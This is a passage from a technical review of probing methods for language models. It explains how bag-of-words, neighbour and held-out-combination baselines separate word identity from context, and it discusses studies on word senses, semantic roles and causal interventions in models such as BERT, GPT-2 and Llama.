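The other probe predicted how many links separate each pair of words. Its score was the rank correlation between predicted and true distances. A baseline ignored the words and gave every sentence of the same length the same typical structure. BERT's lead over this baseline fell 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

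Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes had partly relied on the meanings of words. They don't conclude that the models fail to encode syntax, because the probes may have failed to detect it. Training on normal sentences rewards a probe for using meaning, even if the layer also encodes structure independently of meaning. A fairer test would train the probe on nonsense sentences too, but the researchers didn't have enough invented words. Strings of unfamiliar subwords may also disrupt the models' processing in ways that have little to do with syntax.

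BERT's remaining lead of 20.4 points is better evidence that it encodes information about context than success on ordinary held-out words would be. Static vectors can supply little about an invented word beyond its spelling, including its ending, and the baseline had that information through fastText, along with the word's position. But the test kept some real words, particularly function words such as "the", which give strong clues about nearby links.

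Hall Maudslay and Cotterell add that even a perfect score would not establish a deep grasp of syntax, because the probes predict only a simplified structure. Five words can form only 125 different trees if the links have no direction or label, and some of those trees are much more common than others. Adding directions and the 36 types of label in their data raises the number of possible trees to more than a billion.

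## Holding the word fixed to see what context adds

The most direct way to rule out token identity as the source of a probe's accuracy is to test the probe on a single word whose label changes from sentence to sentence. If every test token is "run", the probe cannot use the word's identity to distinguish nouns from verbs.

### One word, two labels

Suppose a researcher collects 100 test sentences containing "run", 50 with the noun and 50 with the verb, and balances the training sentences likewise. The word alone then leaves one bit of uncertainty about the label, so the lookup baseline and any probe on static embeddings score 50%. A probe on a deeper layer that reliably beats 50% must be using context.

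With several words, the researcher has to balance each one separately. If "run" is a verb 30 times and a noun 10 times, while "love" is a verb 10 times and a noun 30 times, the labels are balanced overall, but a lookup baseline still scores 75%.

Beating 50% doesn't take much context, though. Suppose these words come before "run" in the 100 test sentences:

| Previous word | Noun | Verb |
|---|---|---|
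| a, the | 40 | 0 |
| to, they | 0 | 40 |
| morning | 10 | 10 |

A list that assigns one label to each previous word gets 90% right, and knowing the previous word removes 0.8 of the 1 bit of uncertainty. A probe that scores 90% may therefore be detecting only a trace of "the" or "to" in the hidden state. The informative cases are the 20 tokens after "morning", as in "a morning run" and "each morning run two laps", because both the word and the previous word are fixed and the list gets only 50% right.

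### Word senses in individual neurons

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, held the word fixed, using 407 English nouns and verbs with at least two meanings, such as "bank". They studied the activations of neurons inside each layer's feed-forward network, rather than hidden states, in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters.

They compared pairs of sentences in four conditions, depending on whether the two target words had the same form and whether they had the same meaning. In every model, activations were more similar for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. In Llama 2 70B, the average cosine similarities were 0.117 and 0.076. To follow this across layers, they defined a ratio:

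R_lex = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word, same meaning − different word, different meaning)

Each term is an average similarity. A ratio above zero means that sharing a word form matters more than sharing a meaning. The ratio fell from 0.74 in GPT-2's first layer to 0.29 in its last, and from 0.91 to a low of 0.25 in Llama 2 13B. Word form becomes less dominant with depth, but it still outweighs meaning at every layer.

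Ait Hou and Hwa also trained linear probes to distinguish two senses of the same word in GPT-2. Probes on random neurons were right 68.9% of the time. Probes on "sense-selective" neurons, whose activations differed strongly between the two senses, were right 91.1% of the time, and those on "sense-blind" neurons 41.9%. Probes on all three groups identified the word form about 85% of the time.

The 91.1% is probably too high, because the researchers seem to have selected the neurons using the same sentences they used to test the probes. The 41.9% may be too low, because they tested each sentence with a probe trained on all the others. If the senses are balanced, leaving out one sentence makes its sense the rarer one in training, so an uninformative probe tends to guess wrong. The result for random neurons has neither problem and is well above 50%.

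The topic of the sentence might explain that result, even though word identity can't. "Loan" suggests one meaning of "bank" and "river" another, so a classifier that only counted the other words in the sentence might do just as well.

### What neighbouring words give away

Hidden states contain a lot of information about nearby words. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, trained small MLP probes to predict a word's neighbours from its hidden state alone, out of 8,282 possible word types. The table gives the highest accuracy at any layer of BERT Base.

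| Word to predict | Accuracy | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Next word | 62.3% | 3 |
| Previous word | 51.2% | 2 |
| Two words away | 24.2% | 6 |
| Three words away | 14.7% | 5 |

At layer 0, these accuracies were about 6% to 12%. They probably understate what a probe could use, since confusing "walk" with "walked" counts as an error here but would hardly matter for many tasks.

Kunz and Kuhlmann propose that before claiming to have found linguistic structure, researchers should reject the "context-only hypothesis", which holds that the probe uses only the identities of neighbouring words. Comparisons with random labels or static embeddings can't rule this out, because neither contains information about the neighbours. An untrained network does mix in that information, but it may be harder for a probe to read there than in the trained network.

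The hypothesis could also explain why probes tend to read parts of speech best from early layers and relations between words best from middle ones. In BERT, adjacent words are easiest to read from early layers and more distant words from middle layers, so this pattern could reflect which neighbours each task needs. Some researchers instead interpret it as the model analyzing a sentence in stages.

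A researcher can't remove information about the neighbouring words from a hidden state, but can choose sentences in which those words don't predict the label. Kunz and Kuhlmann therefore seem too pessimistic in doubting that any baseline can settle the matter until researchers fully understand the model.

### Same words, different roles

"The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" contain the same words, but the dog is the agent (the one acting) in the first and the patient (the one acted on) in the second. A classifier that ignores word order can't distinguish the two sentences, so it assigns the dog the same role in both and is right in exactly one. It also can't distinguish "greed can blind love" from "love can blind greed."

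The data has to include both orders, such as dogs chasing cats and cats chasing dogs. If dogs always do the chasing, a classifier can learn who usually chases instead of who does it in a given sentence. Reversals such as "the patient examined the doctor" prevent this. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) uses them as controls for Llama 3.2 3B.

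Adding passive sentences also defeats the rule that the first noun is the agent:

| Sentence | Role of "dog" | Order of "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| The dog chased the cat. | agent | first |
| The cat chased the dog. | patient | second |
| The dog was chased by the cat. | patient | first |
| The cat was chased by the dog. | agent | second |

Order alone now gives 50%, but the neighbouring words still help. Knowing one word on each side of "dog" settles the first and third sentences but not the other two, so the best possible score is 75%. Knowing two words on each side gives 100%, because "by the dog" differs from "chased the dog".

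Longer sentences can put the clue further from the word. In "the dog that the old man owned chased the cat" and "the dog that the old man owned was chased by the cat", the five words after "dog" are the same. In a decoder-only model, the hidden state at "dog" is also the same, so the probe has to read a later position, such as the full stop.

At the full stop, a linear probe is more informative than an MLP, because an MLP could work out the dog's role itself by combining word order and voice. Suppose the layer encodes only whether "dog" comes first and whether the sentence is passive. A linear probe adds *a* to its score for "agent" if "dog" comes first, *b* if the sentence is passive, and a constant *c*. For the two agent sentences, *a* + *c* and *b* + *c* must both be positive. For the two patient sentences, *c* and *a* + *b* + *c* must both be negative. But both pairs add up to *a* + *b*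 + 2*c*, which can't be both positive and negative. So if a linear probe gets all four sentences right, the layer must encode something more than these two separate facts.

A study of composition therefore needs three checks:

1. **A bag-of-words baseline.** Train the same kind of probe on the sum of the static vectors of all the words in the sentence. If it beats chance, the choice of words gives away some of the answers.
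2. **A neighbour baseline.** Train the probe on the static vectors of the nearest words, joined in order, then widen the window. The layer should beat this baseline, or the researcher should use sentences on which the baseline is at chance.
3. **Held-out combinations.** Train the probe on sentences with "dog" and sentences with "chased", but never on a sentence where the dog chases or is chased. Unlike in a test with held-out words, every word is familiar, so failure can't be due to an unknown word. Both roles have to be missing, because a probe that had seen only chased dogs might learn the wrong answer.

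The probe on the neighbour baseline should be no more powerful than the probe on the layer, because a powerful probe with a wide enough window could work out the sentence's structure on its own. The number of dimensions can also affect the comparison. When Kunz and Kuhlmann joined ELMo's static vector to a copy of itself to match the size of layer 1, the doubled vector outperformed layer 1 on dependency labels with up to 2,048 training examples, even though the copy added no information.

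### Ettinger's test of sentence vectors

In *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations*, Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues (2018) used two of these checks on recurrent networks that turn a sentence into one vector. Their program generated sentences with known meanings, so that the same event could appear in active sentences, passive sentences and relative clauses. An MLP probe received the sentence vector, a noun and a verb, and predicted whether the noun was the verb's agent. The noun–verb combinations in the test data never occurred in training.

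For comparison, the probe had two other tasks: predicting whether the noun came before the verb, and predicting whether a given verb was negated. In the negation task, adverbs separated "not" from its verb, and some of the adverbs occurred only in the test data. The table gives accuracy, with chance at 50%.

| Sentence vector | Word order | Agent | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 55.0 | 51.3 | 50.9 |
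| Denoising autoencoder | 92.9 | 63.7 | 99.0 |
| Skip-Thought, one direction | 93.2 | 62.3 | 96.6 |
| Skip-Thought, both directions | 88.7 | 63.2 | 74.7 |
| InferSent | 86.4 | 50.1 | 97.2 |

The first row is the bag-of-words check, because averaging the word vectors discards their order. It scores close to chance on all three tasks, but averaging doesn't guarantee that result. Ettinger and colleagues cite an earlier study in which such averages predicted word order with 70% accuracy, because some words usually come before others in natural text.

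The networks clearly preserved word order, but the probes were at most 64% accurate at identifying agents. These networks are obsolete, and the low scores don't prove that the information was missing, because 4,000 training examples may have been too few for the probes.

The high scores on negation pass the bag-of-words check, but Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the networks simply linked "not" to the next verb, however many adverbs came between. This rule uses word order but doesn't require analyzing the sentence. Neither the bag-of-words check nor new adverbs can detect it. That would require sentences in which "not" negates a verb other than the next one.

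### Swapped subjects and objects

In ordinary text, the words alone often reveal who did what. Given "chef", "chop" and "onion", a reader can guess that the chef is the subject. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, trained MLP probes on ordinary sentences to distinguish subjects from objects in BERT and GPT-2. They then tested the probes separately on nouns whose role a probe on static embeddings would predict correctly and on nouns whose role it would get wrong.

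Accuracy was high from layer 0 onward for nouns in their expected roles, but became high only after the middle layers for nouns in unexpected roles. Most nouns have the expected role, so a single average would have made BERT appear to encode grammatical role from the start.

Papadimitriou and colleagues also swapped subjects and objects to produce sentences like "the onion chopped the chef". In the higher layers, the probes usually classified the same noun correctly in both versions, so the set of words in the sentence can't explain their success. To test whether a noun's rough position could explain it, they trained and tested probes on sentences in which they had shuffled the words, moving none by more than two places. Accuracy fell close to chance on nouns in unexpected roles.

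The shuffling shows that the probe didn't rely only on whether the noun came early or late in the sentence. But it also changes which words are next to the noun, so the probe on the normal sentences might still have used a cue such as a verb just before the noun.

*Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT* (2025) also used rearranged words to test probes that detect a noun repeated around "to", as in "day to day". The probes distinguished real examples from rearranged ones, most accurately at layer 9. But none of the rearranged phrases was a real example, so a probe that rejected anything unusual would have done just as well. Swapping subjects and objects avoids this problem because either answer can still be correct.

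Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, reached a more negative conclusion about BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B. In all four models, the vector for "the lawyer saved the author" was more similar to the vector for "the author saved the lawyer" than to the one for its passive, "the author was saved by the lawyer". People judged the sentence to be more similar to its passive. This shows that sentence form affects the vectors more than roles do, but a probe could still find roles in a small part of the vector.

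To look for role information in the hidden states, Denning and colleagues wrote 1,200 sentences about giving, using 12 sentence structures. They subtracted one sentence's vector from another's and trained a linear classifier to tell from the difference whether both sentences had the same giver. They trained it on ten structures, tested it on the other two, and found little evidence of role information.

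The design of the classifier may explain this result. Suppose a layer contains a number that is +1 when the man is the giver and −1 when the woman is. Subtracting one sentence's number from the other's gives 0 if the giver is the same and either 2 or −2 if it differs. No linear boundary can put 0 on one side and both 2 and −2 on the other. Since 2 and −2 are equally common, training would not push the classifier towards either one. A linear classifier could therefore fail even if the role could be read perfectly from each sentence alone. Joining the two vectors, which Denning and colleagues also tried, has the same problem. They did find clear role information in some of BERT's attention heads, the components that determine how much each word draws on the others.

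*A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tests the four-sentence design through a model's answers. The sentences describe a doctor and a lawyer treating each other, in active and passive form, and the question is always who treated someone. The score is the logarithm of the probability of "doctor" divided by that of "lawyer":

| Role of the doctor | Mentioned first | Mentioned second |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | +8.75 | +8.37 |
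| Patient | −1.00 | −2.38 |

The sign of each score depends on the role, not the order. The four scores average about +3.4, a strong bias toward "doctor", perhaps because doctors usually do the treating. Changing the role shifts the score by about 10 on average, enough to overcome the bias. Neither a bag of words nor order alone can produce this pattern, but a local cue such as "by the doctor" could.

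### Probes built from words and roles

If a layer encodes how words combine, it should be possible to describe the form of that encoding. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, test one proposal, in which the model has a vector f for each word (the "filler") and a vector r for each role. It combines them with the tensor product ⊗, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. Leaving out the verb, "the dog chased the cat" becomes

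f_dog ⊗ r_subject + f_cat ⊗ r_object

Subtracting the same expression for "the cat chased the dog" leaves

(f_dog − f_cat) ⊗ (r_subject − r_object)

This difference is zero only if the two words or the two roles have identical vectors. Otherwise, the two sentences have different encodings, even though their sums of word vectors are the same. A linear probe can recover the subject by multiplying the encoding by a vector u chosen so that r_subject · u = 1 and r_object · u = 0, which removes the object term and leaves f_dog.

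Zhang and McCoy fitted this formula to sentences like "the actor will see the chef", with 77 possible occupations as subject and object. The formula explained about 71% of the variation in Qwen3-8B's last-layer hidden state at the full stop. They calculated the weights of a linear probe for each role from the fitted formula instead of training one. The calculated probes identified the subject 99.7% of the time and the object 98.3% of the time, while trained probes identified each 99.9% of the time. Guessing would be right about 1.3% of the time.

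They also tested noun–role combinations missing from the fitting data, in which seven nouns never occurred as subjects and seven others never occurred as objects. For models designed to embed whole sentences, the formula explained 95.1% of the variation in the vectors on sentences with the missing combinations, compared with 97.3% on sentences with familiar ones. A formula that used a separate memorized vector for every noun–role pair would not generalize this way.

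These results are strong evidence against a bag-of-words explanation, but they don't distinguish grammatical role from position. Every sentence follows the same template, so the subject is always the second word, just before "will", and the object is always the sixth. "Second word" would therefore work as well as "subject" in the formula. Fitting the formula to active sentences and testing it on passive ones would separate the two.

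### Requests with misleading wording

Another way to test for reliance on particular words is to make those words point to the wrong answer. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict what a model would need to fulfil a user's request. Each request has three labels, which record whether it requires outside information, whether it requires calculation or reasoning, and whether it changes something, as booking a flight does.

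The probes read the last token of the formatted prompt. The chat template supplies this token, so it is the same for every request, and its identity reveals nothing about the labels. The wording of the request might still reveal them, so Choo and colleagues wrote 220 requests with misleading cues. One states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, then asks how many it lists. The title suggests a need to check live inventory, but the request already contains the answer.

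The table compares the probes on Llama 3.1 8B with three classifiers that don't use Llama. The bag of words counts words and pairs of adjacent words, the n-gram classifier adds short character sequences, and E5 is a separate model that turns the whole request into a vector. Each score is the percentage of requests for which a classifier got all three labels right.

| Classifier | 920 ordinary requests | 220 misleading requests |
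|---|---|---|
| Llama probes | 94.02 | 60.45 |
| Bag of words | 83.26 | 38.64 |
| N-grams | 85.98 | 35.91 |
| E5 | 84.13 | 37.27 |

On the misleading requests, the Llama probes' lead over the bag of words grew from about 11 points to 22, so they must be using something that the bag of words didn't learn from the same 1,600 training requests. But the probes also lost a third of their accuracy, so misleading words evidently affect them too. Probes on Qwen 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B had similar leads over the bag of words.

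The comparison doesn't establish composition. A word-based classifier trained on some misleading requests might learn better cues, such as whether the request contains a number. Llama may also represent the topic of a request better than E5 does. Because all eight combinations of labels occurred in training, the test doesn't show whether the probes could handle a new one. A stricter test would rearrange the same words into requests with different labels.

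### Whether the model uses the information

A probe that passes every check shows only that the layer contains the information, and later layers may not use it. In the study by Choo and colleagues, Llama assigned all three labels correctly to only 68% of the ordinary requests when asked directly, 26 percentage points below the probes. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the probes had 1,600 training examples and the prompt had four. Choo and colleagues note that they didn't test whether Llama uses this information to choose tools.

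To test whether a model uses the information it encodes, a researcher has to change the hidden state or some neurons and check whether the output changes as predicted. Ait Hou and Hwa replaced the activations of selected neurons in GPT-2 with their averages and measured the change in perplexity, which rises when the model predicts a text less well.

| Neurons replaced | Sentences with sense A | Sentences with sense B |
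|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Replacing the neurons for sense B mainly affected sentences with that sense, which is good evidence that GPT-2 uses them. The evidence for sense A is weak, since replacing random neurons changed perplexity more than replacing the neurons for sense A did.

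A lack of effect is harder to interpret. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), removing neurons associated with agents lowered role-labelling performance by 8.3% in Pythia-70M but had no clear effect in Pythia-410M. The larger model may not need those neurons, or it may spread the same information over many others.

Editing the information is more precise than removing it. Zhang and McCoy gave OLMo 2 13B a sentence such as "the actor will see the student", followed by "the student will be seen by the", and observed which noun it predicted next. Copying in hidden states from a prompt about a linguist could change the answer to "linguist". Edits calculated from their formula had almost exactly the same effect as copying, with a correlation of 0.9998 across layers and positions, so the formula captures differences that affect the output. But the model could answer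 correctly without using roles by naming the person the second sentence hasn't mentioned yet. Swapping the roles of two people would be a better test of whether the model uses roles.

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes an intervention that can distinguish structure from position. One edit to the hidden states of GPT-OSS changes its output from "the dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" to "the dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian". Another changes "the dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" to "the dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian". Both edits move "popular" from the fifth word to the eighth, but the first moves it from the phrase after "behind" to the object of the verb, and the second does the reverse. Each edit should also work on the other sentence if GPT-OSS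 tracks only position, but not if it tracks structure.
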